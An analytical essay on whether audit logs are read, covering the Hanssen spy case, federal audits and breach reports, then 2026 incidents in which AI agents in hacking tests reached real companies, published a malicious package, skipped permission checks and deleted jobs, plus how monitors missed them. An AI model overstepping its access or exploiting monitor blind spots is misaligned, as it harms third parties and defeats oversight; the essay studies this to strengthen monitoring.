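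*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) used alerts from a working centre that monitors other organisations' networks. One large educational institution had produced over 28 million alerts since June 2022. That is nearly 30,000 a day, even if collection continued until the paper was published in January 2025. The total includes alerts from rules the centre had suppressed, so its analysts would not have seen them all.

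*SherAgent* covers a centre that received thousands of alerts a day in December 2025. Filtering and removing duplicates still left hundreds of high-priority alerts that needed manual investigation. At 10 to 20 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 6 to 13 analysts a full day. Over half of the 596 alerts the researchers examined were of a kind that had not occurred before, so analysts could not settle them by looking up earlier decisions.

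These volumes vary so widely that a site cannot estimate its own from a published average. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) found no standard benchmark, and reported volumes ranged from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand.

Most alerts are harmless, including most of those that nobody investigates. But 60% of respondents in Prophet Security's 2026 survey said that an uninvestigated alert had later turned into an incident that exposed data, disrupted operations or created a business risk. This figure is also self-reported, and it doesn't show how often such incidents happened.

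Most teams start with the alerts their programs rate most severe. Intezer, which sells alert-handling software, analysed its customers' alerts for *Alert fatigue is costing you* and found that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents had begun with an alert rated low-severity or informational. It estimates that an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year would miss about 50 real threats by leaving such alerts unopened. If those 50 are 1% of all its incidents, there are about 5,000 in total, or one for every 90 alerts. A team that works down from the most severe alerts would therefore find most incidents but miss about one a week.

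## Checking whether anyone reads the trail

A security team that leaves 40% of its alerts unopened still looks at the other 60%, but some organisations have kept audit trails for years without anyone reading them. Often this came out only when an investigator needed the records for something else. The best-documented case is at the FBI, where an agent selling secrets to Moscow used the bureau's files to check whether anyone suspected him.

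### The searches of Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Soviet and then Russian intelligence, with long breaks, from 1979 until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. The attorney general then asked William Webster, a former FBI director, to lead the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs. Its staff held about 400 interviews and spoke with Hanssen four times. Two public reports describe how he used the FBI's computers: the commission's *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

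In his last period of spying, which began in 1999, Hanssen took most of his material from Automated Case Support (ACS), the system that had held the FBI's case files since 1995. He was then the bureau's liaison at the State Department, where he had a desktop computer connected to ACS and almost no supervision. His ordinary account let him read about espionage cases he had no part in. The FBI later determined that about 500 of the documents he opened should have been more tightly restricted, but much of the rest was open to users generally.

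Hanssen also used ACS to protect himself, and sometimes apparently out of curiosity:

| What he searched for | What he could learn |
|---|---|
| His own name in several spellings, and his home address | whether the FBI was investigating him |
| Names of agents on espionage squads, code names of their investigations, the word "espionage" | whom the bureau suspected |
| Documents about "dead drops" (hidden places for exchanging packages), and files on surveillance resources | whether agents were watching the places he used |
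| "Hillary", "Chelsea" and "Clinton", over twenty times, and the FBI's director | nothing obviously useful to a spy |

ACS kept a log of his activity. The Commission thought any one of his searches about himself or the espionage squads might have alerted an auditor, but said none did because computer audit logs "generally go unreviewed". According to the inspector general, the FBI did not review audit trails unless someone had already alleged wrongdoing. ACS had the audit function that Justice Department regulations required, but the bureau rarely used it before the arrest.

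In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across the FBI's most important Russian espionage investigation on ACS. The investigators were unknowingly looking for him, but had wrongly settled on a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. Staff had uploaded many of the case documents to ACS by mistake. A check of who was reading them could have turned up Hanssen, an FBI agent at the State Department with no role in the case. The bureau continued to pursue the CIA officer until late 2000, when it received information that identified Hanssen.

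Once the FBI had the right suspect, the log became very useful. Staff used it to identify thousands of files that Hanssen had downloaded, or had displayed long enough to read or print, though they could not tell how many he had passed on. Investigators had far less to work with in 1986, when they tried to find out how Moscow had identified two KGB officers working for the FBI. Document controls were so poor that they could not establish who in the bureau had had access to the two cases.

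### Whether a reviewer would have caught him

The Commission was sure that an auditing program would have flagged Hanssen's searches about himself, and the inspector general concluded that an audit would have shown he was worth investigating. These judgements were easier to make because both already knew whom to look for.

Their conclusion is still plausible, because one simple rule would have worked without a suspect. A program could check every search for the searcher's own name and home address. The name alone would cause false alarms, because agents might search for it to find reports they had written. But few would have a work reason to look up their own address, and fewer still would also search for dead drops.

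Someone would then have had to act on the alarm. Computer specialists once found a password-breaking program that Hanssen had installed on his office computer, and referred the matter to the security programs manager. Hanssen said he had needed an administrator's password to connect a colour printer. The bureau did not discipline him, and nobody noted the incident in his personnel or security file.

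Reading the ACS log could not have prevented the worst of the harm. The inspector general connects the execution of at least three sources to Hanssen's spying between 1985 and 1991, and ACS did not exist until 1995. During his earlier periods of spying, he took much of his material from documents that crossed his desk, conversations and other computer systems. The Commission, however, attributes the execution or imprisonment of several sources to his use of ACS.

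Review might have deterred Hanssen, as the National Computer Security Center hoped auditing would. He told the Commission that he probably would not have made such queries if the FBI had been monitoring computer use. He had built databases for the bureau, so he was well placed to know how little it checked. However, when the inspector general's staff asked which security measure would have deterred him most, he named financial disclosure. Both statements come from a convicted spy who had agreed to cooperate, so they are weak evidence about what he would have done.

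### What the FBI did next

Shortly after the arrest, the FBI's director ordered regular reviews of who had opened the files of the most sensitive cases. *Enhancements to the FBI's Internal Security* (Senser, 2002), Senate testimony by the bureau's new head of security, describes these reviews. Agents already met their supervisors every 90 days to discuss each case. At these meetings they now also went through a list of everyone who had opened the case's documents, and the agent had to resolve any access that nobody could explain. ACS had contained the tools for this from the start, but few users knew about them or how to reach them.

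Senser called the new process an excellent start but still inadequate, mainly because ACS was so hard to use. The process also covered only part of what Hanssen had done. A list of the people who opened a case would show an outsider reading it, up to 90 days late, but not a person who searched for his own name and found nothing, because that search opens no case.

In August 2003, more than two years after the arrest, the inspector general still considered ACS insecure. The review depended on the agents who ran the cases, with no independent reviewer, and those agents got no immediate notice when someone tried to open a file without permission. The 21 recommendations included a program to detect employees who used the FBI's computers to check whether they were under investigation. The FBI replied that technical changes to ACS made little business sense because it planned to replace the system.

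### Inspections of federal agencies

The FBI's failure could have been unusual, so it helps to look at inspections of other agencies that no spy scandal had prompted. Between March and May 1999, staff of the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration visited 24 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sites to examine the security of their local networks, and reported the findings in *The Internal Revenue Service Can Improve Software-Based Access Controls* (2000).

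Only two of the IRS's operating divisions recorded and reviewed their network audit trails nationwide, and both looked only at who had logged in. No division checked what people did on the networks after logging in. A login review would catch a stranger using an account at an odd hour, but not a clerk who looked up a neighbour's tax return.

The IRS manual already required network administrators to produce audit trails and pass them to managers for review. It did not specify which systems this covered, so managers interpreted the requirement for themselves. One division had begun reviewing its servers on its own initiative, while managers elsewhere were waiting for instructions from the national office. Some servers and workstations had no audit trail switched on.

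The Treasury inspector general also found twelve former employees whose accounts might still have worked, in some cases up to five months after they left. The inspectors could have checked whether any of the twelve had logged in if there had been records, even ones nobody had read before, but there were none.

These findings cover local networks at 24 of more than 1,000 IRS facilities, and the inspectors did not choose the sites at random. The finding about the divisions is firmer because it concerns whether a national practice of review existed.

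The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Information Security* (1998) combined more than 80 audit reports on the 24 largest agencies. Auditors had examined data access controls at 23 of them and found significant weaknesses at all 23. One problem GAO described was that records of user activity did not exist, were not in a usable format, or "were too voluminous to be practical".

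That passage confirms that the volume of a trail could stop people from reviewing it, but the survey does not show that all 23 agencies left their logs unread. GAO did not count the agencies that did, and weak access control also includes shared passwords and accounts that still worked after their owners had left.

GAO's *Information Security* (2000) repeated the exercise with more than 50 newer reports and found weak access controls at all 24 agencies. GAO thought the higher numbers probably reflected more thorough audits, not worse security. At one agency, system support staff could change the audit log, so they could have done something improper and deleted the record of it, and even a reviewer who read the whole log would have missed it.

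The same report describes a Social Security Administration employee who made unauthorised queries from 1993 to November 1997. An anonymous tip started the investigation, which found many other improper queries, including some about the earnings of a local bank president, a pharmacist and a psychologist. The employee pleaded guilty, repaid $4,658 and agreed to resign. As with Hanssen, investigators could reconstruct years of misuse once they had a suspect, but nobody had noticed it while it was happening.

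### When the inspectors are the intruders

Inspectors who ask managers about log review get the managers' account. GAO's *Computer Security* (1998) describes a more direct test, in which GAO and a major accounting firm tried to break into the State Department's unclassified systems. The testers reached sensitive information and could have deleted data, shut down servers and eliminated audit trails.

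The department had agreed to the tests, and its staff physically watched the testers at work. The rules limited testing to the headquarters building between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. and required GAO to tell the department beforehand which types of test it planned. Real intruders would give no notice and could work at night, but the department's computer defences largely failed to detect even this intrusion.

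GAO's 2000 survey described a similar result at another agency, where staff neither recognised nor recorded much of the intrusion testing. The problem reports they did write underestimated how serious it was.

These tests are better evidence than interviews because the testers knew what they had done and could check whether anyone noticed. However, GAO does not report the number of attempts and detections, so readers cannot calculate a detection rate. The results also do not separate events the systems never recorded from events they recorded but nobody read, and those two failures need different remedies.

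### Scores for logging

Recent federal figures are more precise, but they mostly measure something else. In 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, defined levels of event logging and gave agencies until August 2023 to reach the highest, tier 3. GAO reported in December 2023 how far 23 agencies had got:

| Level in August 2023 | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Tier 3, advanced | 3 |
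| Tier 1, basic | 3 |
| Tier 0, not effective | 17 |

The three agencies that met the deadline were the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, according to Government Executive (2023). Lack of staff was one reason the others failed. Slides on the findings from the National Academies show that eight of the 23 agencies described staffing as a gap or challenge in meeting the logging rules. One official expected to need a team three times as large to comply with some of the rules.

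A tier describes what an agency is equipped to do with its logs. A tier 3 agency might have a complete trail that nobody opened last month, and a tier 0 agency might carefully read the few logs it keeps, so the tiers don't show that 17 of 23 agencies left their logs unread. The staffing figures are more relevant, since an agency short of people to set up its logs is probably also short of people to read them.

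OMB withdrew the 2021 rules in May 2026. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), the new approach is meant to contain costs and reduce red tape. Each agency must submit a plan for continuously monitoring events and for hunting, investigating and responding to threats, so OMB does expect someone to use the logs.

The maturity model in OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) covers four functions: knowing which systems the agency has, planning its log management, collecting logs and retaining them. Agencies report what percentage of their systems is at each maturity level. The model does not cover log review, so a high score would not show how much of the logs anyone had examined. A C2 rating did not show this either, since it certified that a product could write a record, not that anyone read it.

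A draft bill from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026) would add more reporting of the same kind, requiring the Department of Homeland Security to state how far it has implemented the logging requirements and where the guidance has gaps.

### Breaches that were already in the logs

Outside government, the evidence comes mainly from organisations that had already suffered a breach. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System, a group of hospitals in Florida, paid the US Department of Health and Human Services $5.5 million to settle a case about patients' records. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office every day from April 2011 to April 2012, affecting 80,000 people.

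The department found that the hospital group had not regularly reviewed its records of system activity, a risk the group had identified several times in its own analyses between 2007 and 2012. The payment was a settlement, though it is often called a fine. It also covered the group's failure to remove people's access when they no longer needed it, so the amount does not reflect unread logs alone.

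The telecommunications company Verizon investigates breaches for other firms, and its 2009 *Data Breach Investigations Report* covered 90 confirmed breaches. In 66% of them, the victim's logs held enough evidence to discover the breach if the firm had analysed them more diligently. The figure in the 2010 edition was 86%. Outsiders, such as banks that noticed fraud, discovered 69% of the breaches in the 2009 edition and 61% in the 2010 edition. The 2010 edition added cases from the US Secret Service, so changes between the two years may reflect a different mix of victims.

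These figures show that unread evidence was common among breached firms, but not that nobody had opened the logs. A reviewer may have looked at the right file and missed the relevant lines. An investigator who knows the date of a theft finds its traces far more easily than someone reading the file for the first time.

The figures also leave out every firm whose log review stopped an attack early. Suppose 100 firms each face one attack that will succeed unless log review stops it. Half the firms read their logs, and doing so stops nine attacks in ten. Attackers then breach all 50 firms that don't read their logs and 5 of the 50 that do. An investigator who sees only the 55 victims finds that 50, or 91%, had not read their logs, although the share among all the firms is 50%.

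### Whether most trails went unread

Nobody appears to have published a census or random sample of audit trails, so the claim that most were never examined rests on the kinds of evidence above and on the impressions of people in the field, such as Wetmore's remark that most sites did not examine their logs.

The evidence supports some versions of the claim much better than others:

| Claim | How well the evidence supports it |
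|---|---|
| People never read most of the records that computers wrote | Nearly certain: a day's records from 100 office computers would take one person almost 7,000 working days |
| Some large organisations with sensitive data left trails unread for years | Well established by the FBI and IRS reports |
| Firms that suffered a breach often had unused evidence in their logs | Well supported for Verizon's cases |
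| Most organisations did not review their trails at all | Plausible, but not established |
| Most trails were never examined by anyone | Not established, and "never" is probably too strong |

The first claim is about individual records, and the last two are about whole trails. A site that runs a detection program every night is reviewing its trail, even if no person reads 99.9% of the records. "Never" is also inaccurate for the FBI, where staff eventually examined Hanssen's log very carefully.

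Inspection reports could overstate or understate how often logs go unread. Auditors often go where they expect problems, and they write more about what is wrong than about what works. GAO's surveys avoid part of this bias because they included all of the 24 largest agencies. But most of the audits behind them examined financial statements, so they could have missed unread logs on systems outside their scope.

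A fairly small study could answer the question for a given group of organisations. If researchers drew 100 at random and found that 70 had no working review, the true share would probably lie between about 60% and 78%. They would have to examine the trails directly, because a questionnaire would collect the same kind of answers as the alert surveys.

### Looking for traces of review

A manager or an outside auditor can test a single trail without waiting for such a study. It helps to start with who has opened the log files and when, since this takes little effort and does not depend on anyone's memory. Brown recommended recording access to the audit trail itself, and a site that followed this advice already has the answer. On Linux, an administrator can start collecting it with a rule like this:

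`-a always,exit -F dir=/var/log/audit/ -F perm=r -F auid>=1000 -F auid!=unset -k trail-read`

The kernel then writes a record whenever someone who logged in with an ordinary account opens a file in the log directory for reading, even if that person has since switched to root. The rule leaves out background programs, such as nightly backups, whose reads could be mistaken for a person reading the logs. It also misses people who log in directly as root. Many sites copy their logs to a central search system, where the auditor should check the query history instead.

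After a month, the auditor can compare how often and how long people opened the trail with how much it grew. Suppose the trail grew by 20,000 records a day and its only reader opened it for ten minutes every Friday. At one second per record, the reader had time for 600 of the week's 100,000 to 140,000 records, or about half a per cent. The reader may have chosen those 600 with good queries, so the auditor should ask to see the queries.

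An opened file shows only that someone looked, so the next step is to check what inquiries followed. The IRS inspectors did this when they asked whether managers had investigated and resolved violations in the audit trails. A working review produces phone calls, emails and short case notes like those at Los Alamos, most of them about harmless mistakes. A year without inquiries on a busy system suggests that nobody read the trail or that readers did not follow up on what they saw.

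The auditor should trace some cases in both directions:

- Pick ten records that ought to have raised a question, such as repeated failed logins followed by a success, and look for the inquiry.
- Pick the last 20 security incidents and find out how each one came to light.

If users, outsiders or system failures brought all 20 incidents to light, reviewing the trail contributes little. Provided that the 20 are typical, we can say with 95% confidence that review uncovers fewer than 14% of such incidents. The auditor can also read the notes to see how a case ended. The specialists who found Hanssen's password-breaking program did their job, and the failure came afterwards.

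### Planting test events

The most direct test is to do something suspicious and see whether anyone asks about it. GAO's intrusions into the State Department's systems were a test of this kind, as were the staged intrusions at Los Alamos. A site can run a smaller and safer version:

1. A manager who is senior to the reviewers approves the test and keeps a sealed list of the events. The reviewers know that the site runs such tests, but not when.
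2. Volunteers carry out harmless actions that should raise a question. They might search for their own home address, try to log in to a disabled account, or open a dummy payroll file late at night.
3. After each event, the manager checks that the system recorded it.
4. The manager waits for a fixed time, such as two weeks at a site that reviews its trail weekly, and counts an event as found only if a reviewer asked about it without prompting.
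5. If a reviewer is about to suspend a volunteer or call the police, the manager steps in.

Reviewers should report every suspicious event, even if they think it is a test. Otherwise a real intrusion could go unreported because a reviewer assumed the manager had staged it.

The number of events determines how much the result can prove. If reviewers miss a share p of such events, the chance that they find all of n planted ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 events, this chance falls to 5% when

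p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

So if reviewers find all 30, the site can be 95% confident that their miss rate is below about 10%. The same method gives these limits for other results:

| Events planted | Events missed | Miss rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 30 | 3 | 24% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

A manager needs far fewer planted events to detect that nobody reads the trail. If reviewers usually found half of the planted events, they would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time. A manager who plants five and hears nothing can stop planting them and find out why.

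A site that uses Brown's spot checks can measure its reviewers' miss rate and use it in the earlier estimate, which assumed that reviewers recognise half of what the system records. If reviewers miss 10%, the chance of catching someone after seven acts is 48% instead of 30%.

The calculation assumes that the planted events resemble the real ones and that each is a separate test. The second assumption fails if a program does the reviewing. A program will flag all 30 attempts to log in to a disabled account or miss all 30, depending on whether it has a rule for them, so the 30 events amount to a single test. The manager should therefore plant different types of event. Planting six events of each of five types tests the review more broadly, although finding all six of one type only shows that the miss rate for that type is below 39%.

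Even a varied list contains only the kinds of misuse that its author thought of. The manager can improve it by using real cases, including Hanssen's, and asking someone outside the security team to write part of it.

A reviewer who questions everything can also easily find every planted event, so the manager should count the inquiries about ordinary activity during the same period. If reviewers found all 30 events but opened 3,000 inquiries into harmless activity, at 15 minutes each, they spent 750 hours on false alarms. They are unlikely to keep that up once the test is over.

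When reviewers do miss events, the manager can find out where each one was lost:

| What happened to the event | What to change |
|---|---|
| The system did not record it | the selection of events |
| The system recorded it, but no person or program examined the record | the reviewers' time, or the amount they have to read |
| A program examined the record and raised no alarm | the program's rules or thresholds |
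| A program raised an alarm that nobody opened | the number of alarms, or the order in which people handle them |
| A reviewer saw it and did nothing | training, and the authority to ask questions |

The remedies can work against each other. If a site responds to missed events by recording more, its reviewers have more to read and may miss a larger share on the next test. It is therefore worth repeating the test with new events after each change.

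## Judging whether AI agent logs are read

A manager can plant test events to find out whether anyone reads one site's audit trail. Several AI companies went through an unplanned version of this test in 2026, when a model did something it should not have done, the log recorded it, and nobody noticed for days or months.

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic also publishes details it does not have to disclose, as the commentator thezvi (2026) acknowledged in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Its long list of known failures is therefore not evidence that its competitors read their logs more carefully.

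### What the log of a run contains

An agent runs inside a program called a harness. The harness sends the model its instructions, carries out the tool calls the model asks for, returns the results and usually writes the log. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and find a piece of hidden text. An error had left the test machine connected to the internet, and the model ended up attacking real systems. The log of that run contains four kinds of text:

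| Part of the log | Where the text comes from | Example from the run |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the people running the test | a statement that the model has no internet access |
| Reasoning | the model | a remark that a website's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" |
| Tool calls | the model | the upload of a software package to a public site |
| Tool results | the program or website that answered | data from machines that had installed the package |

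Unlike a C2 record, an agent log often shows what the agent read in a file, because the tool result contains the returned text. But the log covers only what passed between the model and its tools. If an agent runs a script that opens 10,000 files and prints "done", the agent log gains one call and a one-word result, while a fully audited operating system writes at least 10,000 records. A site that needs to know which files the script opened still needs the operating system's audit trail.

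The TCB writes every field of a C2 record, and users can influence little beyond file names and arguments. In an agent log, by contrast, much of the text comes from the agent under review.

### How long a run takes to read

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens of English is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours to read.

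Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and their logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. An average run has 115,000 tokens, which would take 5.8 hours to read. At about four bytes a token, the whole set fills only 10 GB, a third of what Schaufler's busy IRIX server wrote in a day, but one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 62 years to read it.

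The 5.8 hours may be too high, because token totals often measure how much text a model processed and not how much the log contains. With each new call, the harness normally sends the model the whole conversation again. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which tests agents on customer-service tasks, defines an agent's tokens in this way, as the sum of input and output over all the calls in a run. If each of K calls adds the same amount of text and the harness drops nothing, then

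tokens processed = tokens in the log × (K + 1) / 2

If Kapoor and Stroebl's total includes repeated input and a typical run had 20 calls, the average log would hold only 11,000 tokens and take 33 minutes to read.

The gap widens on longer runs. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent ten hours and five million weighted tokens. Output counts twice as much as new input, and repeated input that the provider has stored counts a tenth as much as new input. If new input has a weight of one, an agent that writes 500 tokens per step and gets 1,500 back from its tools would use up this budget after about 211 steps. By then the model would have processed 45 million tokens, but the log would hold 422,000.

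| Run | Tokens in the log | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Stroebl's average, if the total counts repeated input and a run has 20 calls | 11,000 | 33 minutes |
| Kapoor and Stroebl's average, if the total counts each text once | 115,000 | 5.8 hours |
| A run that uses the full budget of *Agent in a Bottle*, with the step sizes above | 422,000 | 21 hours |
| Mythos 5's run of 1,881 actions, assuming 500 tokens an action | 940,000 | 47 hours |

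A company running 100 tasks a day of the size in the first two rows would need between 7 and 72 full-time readers. Reading the run in the last row would probably take a person longer than the model took to complete it, since no run in that group of tests lasted more than about 34 hours.

A reader can save most of this time by looking only at the tool calls. At one second each, skimming Mythos 5's 1,881 actions takes 31 minutes. Skimming has the same weakness as lightweight logging on Unix, which it resembles, because an action that is harmful only because of its target looks like ordinary work.

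### What the log leaves out

Agent logs go through much the same selection and reduction as C2 trails. Harnesses often shorten long tool results before passing them to the model, so that they don't fill its working memory. If an agent prints a file of 100,000 words and the harness passes on the first 5,000, a log of what the model received lacks 95% of the file. That log is the right one for judging what the model had to work with, but an investigator who wants to know what else the file contained needs an unchanged copy of it.

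On long runs, in a step called compaction, the harness also replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. In Mythos 5's run this happened twice, after about 870 and 1,690 actions. Anthropic kept the full transcript, so it could return to any point. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of the answers acknowledged that possibility just before the second compaction, and about 40% did just after it. The summary had evidently left out something that shaped the answers, and a site that kept only the summary could not find out what it was.

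Customers of a model provider may never receive the model's original words. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, Anthropic has by default summarised its models' reasoning since Claude Opus 4. A smaller model also paraphrases most of Claude Fable 5's remarks between tool calls. The purpose is to stop competitors from training their own models on the output. Even a customer who logs everything Fable 5 sends back will therefore have paraphrases in the log.

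Providers also delete logs. Anthropic plans to keep traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep nothing. It wants to detect attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless alone. Thirty days is far shorter than the 188 days Xu and colleagues cited for discovering a sophisticated intrusion.

Some runs leave no log. An Anthropic employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

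### One company's settings

Anthropic's risk report gives the settings it used in mid-2026 to monitor its staff's use of Claude. Two Claude models read the logs after the fact. One reads only the monitored model's response, while the other also reads the request. The first three columns below are from rud.is. I calculated the last with the spot-check formula, assuming the system samples each call independently.

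| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share of calls it reads | Calls needed for an even chance that it reads one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | response | all | 1 |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | response | 5% | 14 |
| Tool calls with a large potential effect, from common coding harnesses | request and response | 25% | 3 |
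| Other traffic with signs of tool use | request and response | 0.2% | 347 |
| Everything else | request and response | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

This scheme selects events by type and adds spot checks. It depends on correct classification, because the same command receives 125 times more attention in a common coding harness than in an unusual one.

A low reading rate matters less when misconduct goes on for a long time. A monitor that reads 0.2% of calls has a 98% chance of reading at least one in a run of 1,881. But if an agent does its damage in a single call, the monitor has a 99.8% chance of missing it.

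A second program filters out false positives and passes about 50 runs a week to researchers. The monitoring still did not cover all use of agents inside the company.

### Seven runs that nobody noticed

Mythos 5's run was one of seven in which Claude models entered outside systems. All seven were capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, a misconfiguration had left the model with internet access.

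In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over a third party's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable.

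| Entry | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | the earliest in April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | a search of transcripts, which Anthropic began after OpenAI announced a similar failure on 21 July |
| Early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic came across unsearched transcripts while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator |

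Anthropic began the review described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) only because of news from another company. The report stresses, correctly, that the review was voluntary and that Anthropic discovered the cases itself. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi raised the same objection to the company's confidence that it would notice a misbehaving model.

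I think the critics are right about the months before July. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, but someone went through them only when an incident elsewhere gave a reason to. C2 audit trails were unread in the same sense. The comparison is imperfect because programs did review some of the transcripts. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had programs review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

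The chance that such a sample would have caught these runs can be estimated. rud.is notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic later tested its monitor on the transcripts, and it flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack, which lasted some 154 actions in the run that Anthropic studied most closely. The chance of at least one flag was therefore

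1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.5)¹⁵⁴ = 14%

For four such runs it would be 46%. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic picked the most aggressive of the four to study and may have used a weaker monitor in April. In Mythos 5's run the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, and the same calculation gives 4%.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. (Anthropic's wording is that Claude could have obtained internet access in these runs, though thezvi treats all of them as having had unintended access.) A C2 site that put off reading its audit trail could blame the volume, but Anthropic's volume was manageable and no one had asked whether a test had reached the internet.

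Answering that question did not require reading the agents' text. A sealed test machine has no reason to contact outside addresses, so a single query on ordinary network logs could have revealed the problem in April. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Only PyPI reacted quickly; its automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour.

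Deleting transcripts after 30 days would have made the search useless. The earliest entries it found were about three months old, and the January case was at least six months old when it surfaced.

### Cases at Meta and in a government test

Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during a test. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted this as the third such case in recent weeks. The model got onto the internet because of an error by Meta's evaluation partner, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026). In a statement carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta compared the case to those at other companies.

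The announcement came six days after Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their own transcripts. Other companies' news may have prompted the search, but the timing doesn't prove it. The Meta case is weaker evidence about whether logs are read than the Anthropic case, where a dated account shows how long the entries went unnoticed.

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, no more than ten days after the first run.

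The people who set up the test and held its logs were much faster here than Anthropic had been with its own tests. But Anthropic still had not seen the transcripts when it published its risk report in mid-August. Even an excellent monitoring program can leave a developer with no information about runs whose logs belong to someone else.

### How well a model reads another model's log

Programs that reviewed C2 trails worked with counts and codes. A language model can read an agent's log as text and judge whether a step fits the task. Anthropic tested three of its own programs on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The cyber classifiers are filters that stop customers from using Claude for attacks. Auto mode checks each of a coding agent's actions before it happens. The offline monitor, whose sampling rates appear above, reads logs afterwards.

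| Program | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions denied | 66% | 7% | 55% |
| Offline monitor | about 1% of actions flagged | run flagged, because the model wrote about the harm it had caused | about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

The classifiers have the best results because they react to the instructions, which describe a hacking exercise, so they would also flag innocent exercises. Anthropic does not use them in these tests because they raise too many flags. If they had flagged all 141,006 runs, only six of the flags would have been real, and an analyst who spent 15 minutes on each run would have needed about 35,000 hours.

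The offline monitor missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. By contrast, the monitor caught the research model's run only because that model's reasoning acknowledged the harm. It flagged nothing in the tool calls or results.

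A site could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate whatever either pass flags. This would probably have caught all three runs. It requires two readings instead of one, and at worst produces as many false alarms as the two passes combined.

Reading a log in small pieces may also help. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own, and the copies labelled 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as signs of the real internet. The copies had the same evidence without the hours of earlier reasoning. But a single result often doesn't show whether the agent had permission.

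People can make the monitor's mistake too. In its July post, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, on the grounds that the models thought their targets were part of a simulation. In September the company wrote that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. Its staff had read the logs but were misled by those statements, which a C2 audit trail does not record.

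### Searching half a billion transcripts

Anthropic first used an agent to search the transcripts, but the search missed a whole set that also had internet access, including the January case. Brown's query about the wrong three users similarly missed the relevant records.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken people about 8,000 working years. A simple scan for public addresses and other signs of internet access narrowed the transcripts to 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

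The four cases were already known, so they served as planted events. The search found all four, and the formula for planted events therefore puts the miss rate below 53% with 95% confidence. Even this weak limit is optimistic, because the people who designed the search knew what the four cases looked like. An entry that left no address or other sign in the transcript would also never have reached Claude.

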